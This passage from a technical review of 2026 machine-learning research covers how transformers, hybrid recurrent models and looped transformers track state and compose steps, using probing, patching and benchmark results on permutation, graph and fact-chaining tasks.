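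The chain helped partly because it already contained the answer. When Qwen3-32B kept the first half of its chain on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it scored 33 per cent, and that half stated the correct answer for 38 per cent of the problems. Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing it. The erasure tests therefore combine the effects of losing intermediate work and losing an answer the model could copy.

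### An architecture chosen for its expressivity

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, used an expressivity argument to design a language model with 7 billion parameters. They started from Olmo 3, a transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet (GDN) layers. A GDN layer is recurrent: it goes through the tokens in order and updates a matrix S of fixed size by the rule

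Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ.

The current token determines the vectors k and v and the numbers α and β, which lie between 0 and 1. If k = (1, −1)/√2 and β is close to 1, the matrix in brackets swaps two coordinates, so a single layer can apply a long series of cup swaps. The factor 2 allows the matrix to have a negative eigenvalue, which a swap requires. Without it, the same matrix would replace both coordinates with their average and erase the difference between them. Since the updates are linear, software can still process a whole sequence in parallel during training.

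The remaining attention layers look up earlier tokens, which a state of fixed size cannot store indefinitely. Merrill and colleagues combined the two abilities in a task called state-based recall. The input contains a list of bits, five pointers into the list and a series of swaps between the pointers, and the model must report the bit at the first pointer's final position. A hybrid can track the swaps with GDN and fetch the bit with attention. A purely recurrent model does not have enough memory, and a transformer cannot solve the task for all lengths if TC0 differs from NC1. With padding, hybrids can solve every problem in NC1, because attention can perform Barrington's translation and GDN can compose the resulting permutations.

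Results from small trained models matched the theory. On state-based recall, the hybrid stayed almost perfect up to 128 swaps and 128 bits, while the transformer and the purely recurrent model got worse. A hybrid without negative eigenvalues fell to 57 per cent at the largest size.

In pretraining, Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49 per cent fewer tokens, and its prediction loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer. After further training with most of Olmo 3's recipe, the hybrid did better on tests of knowledge but scored 10.2 per cent on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam, against 20.4 per cent for Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues suggest that data chosen for the hybrid could reduce this gap, and they found the hybrid's results sensitive to numerical settings.

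For a stricter comparison, they trained transformers and hybrids of 60 million to 1 billion parameters on identical data and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. If the other terms are equal, this difference means about 1.8 times fewer tokens for the same loss. The differences in A and E were not statistically clear.

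It is not obvious why the ability to track swaps should help a model predict web text. Merrill and colleagues' explanation treats language modelling as a large collection of separate tasks, a few common and most rare. The model learns a task once it has seen enough relevant tokens: T if the architecture can express the task, and a larger number T′ if it can only approximate it with a table of common cases. If a share ε of the tasks is inexpressible and the model eventually learns them equally well, B is proportional to

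(1 − ε)T^β + εT′^β.

Greater expressivity then lowers B but leaves the exponent unchanged, which agrees with the measurements. However, many different combinations of values in the formula would produce the same difference in B. Assuming the hybrid can express every task, the formula gives the measured difference if the transformer cannot express a fifth of the tasks and needs about ten times as many tokens for each of those. It gives the same difference if the transformer cannot express a tenth of the tasks and needs nearly fifty times as many tokens for each. No one has measured the fraction of tasks the transformer cannot express or how many more tokens it needs for them.

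Merrill and colleagues also report evidence against their explanation. Hybrids without negative eigenvalues, which failed at state-based recall, predicted text about as well as the others. At 1 billion parameters, they needed 0.667 bits per byte on a set of benchmark texts, compared with 0.669 for the chosen design and 0.682 for the transformer. A hybrid built with Mamba-2, a recurrent layer limited to TC0, needed 0.698, which is consistent with the theory. GDN improved data efficiency in these experiments, but the improvement did not depend on negative eigenvalues, the feature central to the expressivity argument.

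### Four levels of state tracking

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state tracking into four levels, according to how a program may change its variables:

1. It sets each variable once.
2. It can overwrite a variable with a new constant.
3. It can also change a variable based on its own value, as in x = x + 5.
4. It can also swap variables.

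The fourth level contains the word problem for five objects. If TC0 differs from NC1, transformers with averaging attention and logarithmic precision can solve the first three levels but not the fourth. GDN with negative eigenvalues can solve all four.

Without negative eigenvalues, GDN can solve the first two levels and at least part of the third. An earlier theorem that such models cannot compute parity assumed exact arithmetic. For example, a layer might multiply its state by the matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64) at every token. In exact arithmetic, the state stops changing after the first multiplication. If the layer rounds each product to two decimals, the state can alternate between (0.12, 0.15) and (0.11, 0.16), which records whether the number of tokens is odd or even.

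The experiments testing these predictions used models of 275 million parameters, trained on programs with 8 to 256 assignments and tested on programs with up to 64,000. GDN models and hybrids solved the first three levels almost perfectly at every length. Transformers learned the first two levels but failed on longer programs, even when each variable had only one value throughout. With rotary position codes, a common type, they worked up to about ten times the training length, and without position codes they failed immediately beyond it. Limited expressivity could partly explain the failure on the second level but not on the first, because in theory softmax attention with less than logarithmic precision can solve the first level at every length but not all of the second.

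The results on the fourth level agree better with the theory. Transformers did not fully learn programs of the training length. All the recurrent models did, and those with negative eigenvalues also handled programs about ten times longer, while the others failed just beyond the training length. Complexity class predicted which level would be hardest, but not the length at which a model would fail.

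Expressivity also did not ensure that pretraining would produce the skill. Olmo Hybrid can express the fourth level, but neither it nor Olmo 3 scored better than chance on that level at any length. Both reached about 90 per cent on the second level.

Four recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the first two levels but fell to chance on both the third and the fourth between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Sensitivity fits this pattern better than the boundary between TC0 and NC1 does, because that boundary lies between the third and fourth levels, and the models failed on both. The benchmark measures sensitivity as the share of steps at which changing a variable could alter the final result. The median is 0.08 on the first two levels, 0.76 on the third and 0.75 on the fourth. Within the fourth level, the directly trained models also did worse on more sensitive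 programs.

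## Experiments on what looped models learn

Final accuracy does not show whether a looped transformer applies permutations one at a time or combines them in pairs. In 2026, several groups trained looped models on tasks with known intermediate results and tracked those results across loops. Most of the models worked through the problem in order, even when a much shorter method was theoretically possible.

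### A frontier that moves at constant speed

In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers with blocks of two or four layers on word problems for several groups. The models had to give the running product at every position, but the loss measured their output only after the last loop. The maximum sequence length rose from four elements to 32 during training.

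For S4, the group of 24 permutations of four objects, a constant-depth shortcut exists in theory. So does a pairwise scan, which works for every group and takes about log n loops for a sequence of length n. The trained models used neither method and instead solved the sequence from left to right, with each loop adding the same number of correct positions. Zhang and colleagues call the boundary between solved and unsolved positions a computation frontier. After five loops, a model whose frontier moves two positions per loop has solved ten positions, while a scan that doubles its reach in every loop would have solved 32.

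The speed depended on the number of loops in training. A model that trains on n elements with T loops has to solve n/T positions per loop to finish in time, and the S4 models learned to do almost exactly that:

| Loops in training | Positions per loop needed to finish | Median measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Zhang and colleagues fitted a power law to 23 models trained at eight values of n/T. The speed scaled as (n/T)^0.98, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±0.04 on the exponent, so the result is consistent with speed being directly proportional to n/T. Models with many loops could have finished early, but the loss did not reward this.

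Some S4 models were a harder test of the theory because they trained with only about log₂ n + 3 loops, which is eight for 32 elements. That is enough for a pairwise scan, which needs five rounds. The models instead learned to extend a frontier by about two positions per loop, and they ran out of loops before reaching the end. The smallest models averaged 69 per cent accuracy on 32 elements after eight loops. They reached 97 per cent after 16 loops, about twice as many as in training, because the frontier had time to reach the last positions. After 48 loops, their accuracy had fallen to 78 per cent.

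The law also fails when the required speed is too high or too low. On A5, the group of even permutations of five objects, which has 60 elements, models that needed a speed of 4 reached only about 2.5. On parity, the frontier always moved at least about one position per loop, however many loops the model had. Models for addition modulo 60 followed the law when they had plenty of loops but no longer showed the frontier pattern when they had few.

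Zhang and colleagues present the law as an empirical regularity. They have not searched for faster solutions that are equally easy to train, and they would need to find some to show that training avoids them.

### Why converged states hide the algorithm

Researchers often study a looped model by skipping a loop to see whether the answer changes, or by comparing what successive loops do. Once the model has finished, neither test can show which algorithm it used. Suppose a frontier reaches the end of a 32-element input at loop 16, and the model runs for 40 loops. If the hidden states h have settled before loop 30, then G(h) = h, where G is the effect of one loop. Skipping loop 30 changes nothing, and loops 30 and 31 perform the same operation on the same states. Both tests would give the same results for a model that had finished at loop 5 with a pairwise scan.

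Zhang and colleagues tested 64 looped models trained on parity and on adding 1 to a binary number. All had perfect accuracy at the training lengths, but accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Skipping one loop never changed a correct answer in the 50 models with enough solved examples to test, so this test did not predict which models would handle longer inputs. The similarity between successive loops did not predict it either.

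They instead record when each answer settles. For an input of length n, the convergence time τ(n, i) is the first loop at which the decoded answer at position i reaches its final value and stays there. This time is about i/v for a frontier that moves v positions per loop. It grows with log i for a pairwise scan and does not grow with i for a constant-depth shortcut. For example, position 32 settles at about loop 16 for a frontier with v = 2, and at about loop 5 for a scan.

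As a check, Zhang and colleagues built a control model that had no access to element i before loop i, so it had to work serially. On parity, each additional element added exactly one loop to its convergence time.

The measure uses only inputs that the model solves. It also records when an answer becomes readable, which may be later than when the model computed it. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the state at one position after a given loop and let the remaining loops run. Among later positions, the change affected only those the frontier had not yet reached, and the boundary between affected and unaffected positions moved at the measured speed.

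These models had no position codes, so they could get the order of the input only from a causal mask, which prevents later positions from influencing earlier ones. So although the damage never spread to earlier positions, this is not evidence for a frontier.

An A5 model repaired nearly all the damage at the corrupted position itself when that position was behind its frontier, while the S4 and S5 models tested repaired almost none. Two models with similar frontiers can therefore store their results differently.

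Zhang and colleagues also tested which measurements predict success on longer inputs, using three sets of 16 models that differed only in their random seed. The share of a 32-element input that the frontier completed in its normal budget predicted accuracy at lengths 64 and 128, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.90. This share is close to an accuracy score at length 32, which makes the result less surprising.

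### Tied and untied layers

Zhang and colleagues argue that weight tying, the use of the same weights in every loop, causes models to learn the frontier rather than the scan. To isolate its effect, they trained models with 12 layer applications and varied how many of the 12 layers were distinct. In one version, all models had the same width. In the other, models with more distinct layers were narrower, to keep the number of parameters the same. The table gives percentage accuracy on 64 elements.

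| Distinct layers | S4, same width | S4, same parameters | A5, same width | A5, same parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully tied) | 21 | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 27 | 28 | 23 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 27 | 17 | 5 |
| 4 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| 6 | 32 | 25 | 23 | 5 |
| 12 (untied) | 26 | 15 | 15 | 5 |

They conclude that tying is necessary for learning A5 and helps models trained on S4 handle longer inputs. This holds only when the models compared have the same number of parameters. At equal width, the fully tied model scored lowest on both groups. An untied model with as many parameters as the tied one is about a third as wide, which may explain why it fails on A5.

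The table also measures accuracy rather than which algorithm the models learned. Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that ordinary transformers learn scans. Li, Guo and Andreas did find the doubling pattern in their language models, but other untied models have not learned a complete scan.

In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained a four-layer untied transformer on S4 for five million updates. It tracked the exact product for only nine positions. After that, it still predicted whether the product was an odd or even permutation. When it got this right, it picked the correct permutation 8.3 per cent of the time, which is chance among the 12 permutations of that parity. An untied transformer may therefore combine a short exact calculation with a counting shortcut that gives part of the answer.

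The looped models still learned a frontier when Zhang and colleagues added position codes, so a lack of them does not explain why the models learned a frontier rather than a pairwise scan. A pairwise scan has to find elements at particular distances, which is difficult without position codes.

### Why A5 was learnable and S5 was not

The word problems for A5 and S5 are both NC1-complete, so their circuit complexity is no reason to expect one to be harder. In the experiments, 8 of 22 A5 models, each trained with a different seed, learned to track long sequences when they had one loop per element, but no S5 model did so with the same curriculum of increasing lengths.

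The difficulty appeared even with two elements. To combine two permutations, a model has to learn a multiplication table, which has 3,600 entries for A5 and 14,400 for S5. The smallest models learned the A5 table in about 4,000 training steps but had not learned the S5 table after 40,000. Models twice as wide learned the S5 table in 6,500 steps.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the curriculum, training the wider models on pairs alone for 20,000 steps before moving to longer sequences. All ten seeds learned S5, and at twice the training length they answered at least 92 per cent of the inputs completely correctly. The failure therefore came from having to learn the table and the repeated procedure at the same time.

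These models learned a frontier that moves one position per loop. On 32 elements, their accuracy should then equal the number of loops divided by 32, apart from lucky guesses, and the measurements agree closely:

| Loops | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted accuracy (%) | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Measured accuracy (%) | 13 | 26 | 38 | 51 | 78 | 99 |

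Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between A5 and S5 to group size. The comparison supports this, but S5 was the only group of 120 elements they tested. Testing a solvable group of the same size would separate the effect of size from other differences.

The failure also depends on the architecture and training. In *Rotate the Loop*, Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues (2026) trained wider looped models on sequences of 128 elements, using a staged curriculum but no separate stage for pairs. After 32 loops, their baseline gave the correct final product 69 per cent of the time on A5 and 53 per cent on S5. They then changed the linear map that carries the hidden state from one loop to the next. The baseline map shrinks each coordinate by its own factor, whereas the new map rotates pairs of coordinates and shrinks large groups of them together. This raised the scores to 89 per cent on A5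 and 81 per cent on S5, roughly halving the gap between them.

### Forcing a model to work serially

Zhang and colleagues also tried to impose the serial procedure by revealing one input element per loop. This worked on parity but failed on A5, even when they gave the model a target after every loop for the elements revealed so far. Models that saw the whole input from the start sometimes learned A5, so withholding the input made the task harder.

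In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) succeeded by imposing the order only through the training targets. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model, and looped the middle eight of its 24 layers. The model saw all the moves at once, and its output after loop k had to match the arrangement after the first k moves. After every loop, they also rescaled the hidden vectors to their length after the first loop.

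Models trained on at most 16 moves of the five-object problem stayed accurate up to 256 moves in all three seeds. Models trained only on final answers, with the number of loops drawn at random, failed before twice the training length. The method also depended on the rescaling, since models without it failed at little more than twice the training length.

Wang and colleagues used a pretrained model and asked about one object at a time, so the two studies differ in more than how they imposed the order. Their loops advance one move at a time because training required it. The experiment shows that loops can carry out such a procedure for hundreds of steps, and that training only on the final answer is often not enough to teach it.

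### Following links around a cycle

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which every intermediate result is a node in a graph. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in random order, then gives a start node and a number of hops between 1 and 15. The model must name the final node. Training did not supply the intermediate nodes as targets.

The main comparison was between a four-layer block looped eight times (3.2 million parameters) and an untied 32-layer model of the same width (25.7 million). A model counted as solving the task if it reached 80 per cent accuracy at every number of hops. The table gives the number of seeds for which each model solved the task.

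| Learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 | Untied, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

At the highest learning rate, every untied model from 2 to 32 layers failed, as did a 16-layer block looped twice. Two of five untied 32-layer models succeeded at this rate when they were also trained to predict the next token from layers 8, 16 and 24. Untied models can therefore express and learn the solution, but they succeeded over a narrower range of learning rates.

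Weight tying may not be the only reason for the result, because the looped models differed from the untied models in two other ways. They received a code for the current loop, and the output weights of each attention and feed-forward layer started at zero, while the untied models used standard initial weights. Looped models without the loop code still solved the task in three of four seeds, but Sesodia and colleagues report no run in which the untied model's output weights also started at zero. Small initial outputs often make deep networks more stable at high learning rates, so the different initial weights could explain part of the result.

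To locate the intermediate nodes, they trained linear probes on the hidden state just before the answer. A node counted as readable if the probe scored at least 50 percentage points higher than a control probe trained on shuffled labels. The table shows the first layer at which nodes became readable on four-hop problems. Both kinds of model in the table were trained with a learning rate of 0.0003.

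| Model | Seed | First node | Second node | Third node | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped | 42 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped | 43 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped | 44 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Untied | 42 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied | 43 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied | 44 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

In the looped models, the nodes appeared in order, several layers apart, a pattern Sesodia and colleagues call a staircase. In the untied models, most nodes appeared together in the last few layers. The untied models with additional targets had a less regular staircase.

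The probes read only one position, so the untied models may have done most of the computation at other positions. For example, a model could join pairs of links at the positions where the prompt lists them, then move the result to the final position at the end. The late appearance of the nodes shows that the two kinds of model arrange the computation differently, but not which algorithm the untied models used.

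The number of hops per loop depended on the number of layers in the block and the number of loops. On eight-hop problems, a two-layer block with 16 loops advanced about one hop per loop in two of the three seeds examined and finished before its last loop. A four-layer block with eight loops also averaged one hop per loop, although the first hop took about two loops and a later loop covered two hops. An eight-layer block with four loops covered several hops per loop. One of the models with 16 loops answered correctly although six of the seven intermediate nodes never became readable.

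On a 16-node cycle, twelve hops forward lead to the same node as four hops back. The one model that Sesodia and colleagues checked for this shortcut did not take it. Probes found all twelve nodes on the forward route and little sign of the backward route.

### What patching showed

Even if a node can be read from the model's hidden states, the model may not use it to produce the answer. To test this, Sesodia and colleagues ran the model on two prompts that described the same cycle and asked for six hops, but started from different nodes. After a given loop, they copied the hidden states at the position before the answer and at the answer's first digit from one run into the other, then let the model finish.

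In two of the three main seeds, the model always gave the first prompt's answer if the states were copied after the second loop or later. In the third seed, this held only from the sixth loop onwards. The copied states therefore determined which walk the model completed.

A second test used prompts with different cycles and the same start node. Suppose the first run has taken three of its six hops and reached node 7. If the state records only the current node, the second run should continue from node 7 and take the remaining three hops along its own links. The node this predicts appeared in at most 19 per cent of cases in one of five seeds, and no more often than chance (6 per cent) in the other four. It did not appear more often than chance in any model with 16 loops.

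The second test is more demanding because it separates a record of the current node from other information about the walk. The copied states may, for example, also contain information about the links in their own prompt. So patching confirms that the answer depends on these states, but in most seeds it doesn't confirm that later loops simply look up the next link from the current node.

Both models also failed beyond a small number of hops. On cycles of 32 nodes, where no backward route is shorter, the looped model solved up to six hops in one seed, one hop in another and none in the third. The untied model solved one hop in all three seeds. Sesodia and colleagues note that they studied a single artificial task with models of at most about 26 million parameters. They also note that they tried several learning rates on only two of the architectures and probed only four of them.

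### Composing facts stored in the weights

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained models to remember facts and combine them, whereas in the experiments on cycles the prompt contains all the links. For example, to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model must first recall John Lennon and then his wife. The experiment used 40,000 invented facts of this kind. Training included every fact on its own but left 5 per cent of them out of the two-step questions. The researchers tested the models on two-step questions about that 5 per cent.

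A four-layer model failed completely when it ran its block once but succeeded when it looped the block twice or more. An eight-layer model with untied weights also failed completely. The looped models first memorised the training questions, then learned to combine facts that had appeared in other two-step questions, and only much later in training learned to combine the remaining facts.

Weight tying helps because a looped model uses the same layers for both steps, so a fact stored once is available to each. An untied model has to recall the first fact in its early layers and the second in its later layers. If a fact appears only on its own in training, training does not push the model to store it in the later layers, where the second step would need it. The hidden states are consistent with this explanation. On the new combinations, the untied model identified the intermediate entity, but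 only around its seventh layer, and it never went on to produce the answer.

A second experiment tested longer chains of facts. A four-layer block trained with eight loops learned to answer questions of up to 16 steps. With more loops at test time, it could answer questions of up to 24 steps. Untied models with 8, 16 or 24 layers did not answer questions longer than those in their training range, but they also had no way to use extra computation at test time.

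In an early version of this experiment, models trained on up to 40 steps did well on 80, but they did so by ignoring most of the steps. When Kohli and colleagues patched the hidden states on 60-step questions, only the last few relations in the question had much influence. Different entities in that dataset could lead to the same next one, so paths from different starting points could merge and the final relations nearly determined the answer. The researchers then made every relation a permutation of the entities, which keeps the paths apart, and the extreme generalisation disappeared.

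Kohli and colleagues caution that they tested one family of reasoning problems, with small models and a separate token for every entity and relation. They do not claim that the results carry over to large language models.

### Loop budgets, seeds and faster solutions

Zhang et al. and Sesodia et al. both found that models do more per loop when they have fewer loops. Zhang et al. also took A5 models that had already learned the task with one loop per element and retrained them on the logarithmic budget, which raised the frontier's speed from 1 to 2. All four attempts succeeded, whereas most A5 models trained from scratch never learned to track long sequences.

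Running more loops than in training helps only up to a point. It let the S4 frontier reach the last positions and let Kohli and colleagues' models answer longer questions, but accuracy often fell with further loops. Wang and colleagues' models lost the correct answer within a few loops of reaching it, so they needed a signal for when to stop. For a linear frontier, Zhang and colleagues propose stopping after n/v loops, which was close to the best number in their tests.

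Results varied widely between training runs of the same looped model. When Kohli and colleagues used standard initial weights instead of zeros in the output layers, only some of the five seeds could use extra loops, and several got worse with them. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) likewise reports that success on longer inputs varies greatly between runs. A small gap in the number of successful seeds, such as five of five against four of five, is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

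Even serial loops can work in different ways. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) compared two types of looped model on chains of stored facts, both trained to predict only the final answer. One type received the input again at every loop and was trained with as many loops as the input had tokens. It kept the current entity at the final position and selected the next relation in each loop. The other type received the input once and was trained with a varying number of loops. It passed the entity along the sequence, one or two positions per loop, much like the frontier on word problems.

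Patching supported both descriptions. In the first type, replacing the current entity made the model apply its own next relation to the new entity, a kind of result that Sesodia and colleagues rarely obtained. The task is easier in this respect because the links are in the weights and stay the same in every prompt. The two types differ in several design choices, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the change. It does show that a frontier can form without targets for the intermediate results. Zhang and colleagues' models had such targets at every position.

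Other results suggest that looped models can learn faster procedures. Xu and Sato's models composed 64 permutations in six loops, the same number a pairwise scan needs. A linear frontier would have to cover almost eleven positions per loop to do this, compared with the four covered by Zhang and colleagues' S4 models. Zemtsov and colleagues' best A5 models gave the correct final product of 128 elements 81 per cent of the time after 16 loops, for which a linear frontier would have to cover eight positions per loop.

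The linear frontier is a common result of training but probably not a general property of looped transformers. The studies differ in width, position codes, curriculum and how the input enters each loop, and any of these could favour a faster method. Measuring convergence times in the models that need few loops would show whether they combine permutations in pairs or advance the frontier unusually fast.

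## Experiments comparing direct, written and latent reasoning

Most experiments have examined one way of reasoning at a time, so they differ in task, model size and training as well as in method. Cheng and Zhang, in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, trained five versions of one small transformer on the same graph task and compared how they solved it. The versions that fed vectors back into the model learned something close to a forward search, while the others relied on features of the graph that correlated with the right answer. It is unclear whether the reasoning method alone caused this difference.

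### Five versions of one model

The task extends ProsQA, in which the model is given two candidates and must choose the one reachable from a start node. The number of hops is the length of the shortest path to that candidate. Cheng and Zhang trained on 400,000 problems with 3 to 6 hops and tested on problems with 7 to 12.

All five versions have four layers and 256-dimensional vectors. They start from random weights and use the same training problems and optimiser settings.

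| Version | What comes before the answer | Intermediate targets in training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | None |
| Written | A proof, one link per statement | The shortest proof |
| Pause tokens | Six identical blanks | None |
| Full latent | Six continuous thoughts | None |
| Bottleneck latent | Six continuous thoughts, which then replace the prompt | None |

Unlike Coconut, the latent versions are trained without written solutions. The full latent version can attend to the prompt when it answers, while the bottleneck version has to answer from its six thoughts alone.

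On 3 to 6 hops, both latent versions were nearly perfect and the pause-token version was close behind. The written version was also accurate, but less so as the number of hops grew. The direct version did worse and varied more between seeds. On 7 to 12 hops, the bottleneck version was slightly more accurate than the full latent one, and both were clearly more accurate than the pause-token and direct versions. The written version was the least accurate. Cheng and Zhang show these accuracies only in charts and do not give the number of seeds, so the small gap between the two latent versions means little.

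### Cues in the graphs

The paper's results section reports several superficial features that give away the answer, although its description of the task claims there are none. These features come from the procedure that generates ProsQA graphs. Correct candidates tend to have fewer incoming links than wrong ones, and the correct first step from the start node tends to lead to a node with fewer incoming and more outgoing links than the alternatives.

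To find out which versions used these cues, Cheng and Zhang built pairs of problems that differ only in the cue. In one set, they took one or two links that were not part of the proof and pointed them at either the correct or the wrong candidate. This strongly affected the accuracy of the direct and pause-token versions, but had much less effect on the latent versions and almost none on the written one.

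In the other set, the start node had two successors, and the researchers swapped links between them so that each had the other's original numbers of incoming and outgoing links. The written version followed the cue in both its first step and its final answer. The swap had little effect on the other four versions.

These tests are good evidence that the versions depended on different features, because the correct answer and the proof stayed the same within each pair. They do not show that the cues explain the failures on long paths, since the long test problems come from a different procedure.

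### Following the search through the latent steps

Cheng and Zhang compared the models' hidden states with the steps of a breadth-first search. For many pairs of problems, they measured how much the two problems' hidden states differed at a given step, and how much their sets of nodes exactly d links from the start differed. A correlation between these two measures suggests that the state contains information about that set. In both latent versions, the hidden states correlated best with the sets of near nodes at early steps and with those of more distant nodes at later steps. The written version showed some of this pattern, and the other two showed almost none. No version consistently matched a backward search from the candidates.

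This comparison puts the written version at a disadvantage because a shortest proof includes one node per step, while a breadth-first search may hold several. A model that followed its proof exactly would therefore only partly match the search.

The state transplants are a stronger test. Suppose one chain leads from S through A₁, A₂ and so on to A₈, and a separate chain ends in B₈. A changed version of the problem swaps two links, so that A₃ leads to B₄ and B₃ leads to A₄, and S now leads to B₈. The researchers transplant a thought from the changed problem into the original run, and the model continues with the original links.

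If the search has not yet reached the fourth link, the thoughts in the two runs should be much the same, and the answer should stay A₈. If it has passed that link, the new thought contains B₄ or a later node on that chain, and the original links lead from there to B₈.

In the bottleneck version, more distant swaps clearly took effect only at later steps, as this predicts. The full latent version showed this pattern less clearly, and the pause-token version did not show it. For eight-hop problems with a swap at the fourth link, the most effective transplant raised the share of switched answers by 69.9 percentage points.

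The longest problems have twelve hops and only six thoughts, so each thought must cover more than one link. The superposition construction advances one link per thought. That would have been enough for the training problems, so if the bottleneck version followed the linear frontier found in looped models, it should have run out of thoughts after about six hops. The bottleneck version's accuracy barely changed when Cheng and Zhang gave it five or seven thoughts instead of six. The full latent version got worse with five thoughts, and the pause-token version got worse with seven blanks.

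### Eight components out of twenty

To find the parts of the bottleneck version that carry out the search, Cheng and Zhang divided each layer into four attention heads and one feed-forward network, giving 20 components in all. They removed components one at a time by replacing their outputs with averages. They continued as long as the model still chose the same candidate as before in at least 90 per cent of cases and its preference between the candidates was not distorted too much.

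With only the eight remaining components, the model made the same choice as the full model 91.9 per cent of the time, and 90.9 per cent of the time on other problems with 7 to 12 hops. Agreement fell to 52.7 per cent when the researchers removed these eight instead, and to 55.8 per cent when they kept a random eight. Unrelated guesses would agree about half the time. The transplants still worked in the reduced model, with a peak increase of 63.9 points.

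One attention head in the last layer looks up links. When the researchers changed a link's source, the answer changed mainly through the head's keys, which determine where it attends. When they changed the destination, the effect came mainly through the head's values, which determine what it retrieves. The layer's feed-forward network then helps incorporate the retrieved node into the next thought.

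Three heads in the same layer, including this one, compare the current state with the candidates. In one test, Cheng and Zhang replaced these heads' queries with those from a run that started on the other chain. In another, they replaced the candidates' keys with those from a graph in which the candidates at the ends of the two chains were swapped. Either change alone weakened the model's preference for the correct candidate, but making both could restore it.

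The keys must therefore already contain information about where each candidate lies in the graph, which the model gathered while reading the prompt. If that information reaches back several links from the candidates, the forward search does not have to cover the whole path, which could explain how six thoughts handle twelve hops. The pruning could not test this because it did not change how the model reads the prompt or writes the answer. The eight components that remained after pruning therefore account only for how the model updates its thoughts.

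Results for other latent models are less encouraging. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) followed GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters through training on ProsQA. The models stopped responding properly to changes in the required path once their reasoning became fully latent. Audits of existing systems such as Coconut raise similar doubts.

### Why the written version may have failed

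Written reasoning can express this search. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction already covered depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then goes back to try another. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, showed that two layers are enough if the width of the vectors grows in proportion to the number of nodes. They also proved that training on suitable search records can find weights that perform the search, and that the resulting model works on new graphs. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), a three-layer model with written depth-first steps learned its training problems at every graph size tested. Since written steps can carry out the search, Cheng and Zhang's four-layer model must have failed because of how it was trained.

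The choice of proofs is one possible reason. A depth-first record includes dead ends, so the model can try a branch before computing where it leads. A shortest proof contains only correct steps, so the model has to find the branch that reaches a candidate before it can reliably write the first statement. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes this problem for models that learn to write out a path, and Frydenlund studied it on star-shaped graphs.

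For three or more layers, Ma and Sojoudi's construction with k layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) links ahead, which is three links with four layers. A shortest proof of six hops may require a model to look farther than that before its first step. Other weights might let a model look farther, but one that cannot find the correct branch by searching can still reduce its training loss by learning a cue that usually identifies it.

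*On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) compared efficient and inefficient search records for shortest-path problems. A consistent order of exploration, in which the next step was easy to predict, helped training even when it made the records longer. Cheng and Zhang tested only shortest proofs, so their written version is just one way of training a model to write its steps.

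However, the cue on the first step cannot fully explain the failure on long paths. Each long test problem has two separate paths of H links, with 13 − H side nodes attached to each path, for 28 nodes in total. Another 12 links lead into side nodes. The correct first step therefore leads to a node with one incoming link, while side nodes have on average two when H = 7 and seven when H = 12. Since the written version tends to choose nodes with few incoming links, the cue should usually favor the correct first step in these problems.

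Proof length is a more likely cause. The written version saw proofs of at most six statements in training but has to produce proofs of up to twelve in testing. The latent versions always use six thoughts, and the long test graphs all have the same number of nodes and links, so only the written version has to produce a longer output than in training.

For the direct and pause-token versions, the change of procedure removes the cue they relied on, because both candidates in the long problems are the ends of their paths and have exactly one incoming link. Their accuracy would probably fall on such graphs even at three hops. Cheng and Zhang would need short problems built by the same procedure to separate the effect of path length from the effect of the missing cue.

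The cleanest comparison in the study is between pause tokens and latent thoughts, because both versions were trained only on answers and had six extra positions. But the latent version also had more depth, since its six thoughts take 24 layer applications in sequence, while the pause-token version processes the prompt and blanks in four. Training an untied 24-layer model or a looped one would show whether feedback itself made the difference. Cheng and Zhang trained neither and leave looped transformers to future work.

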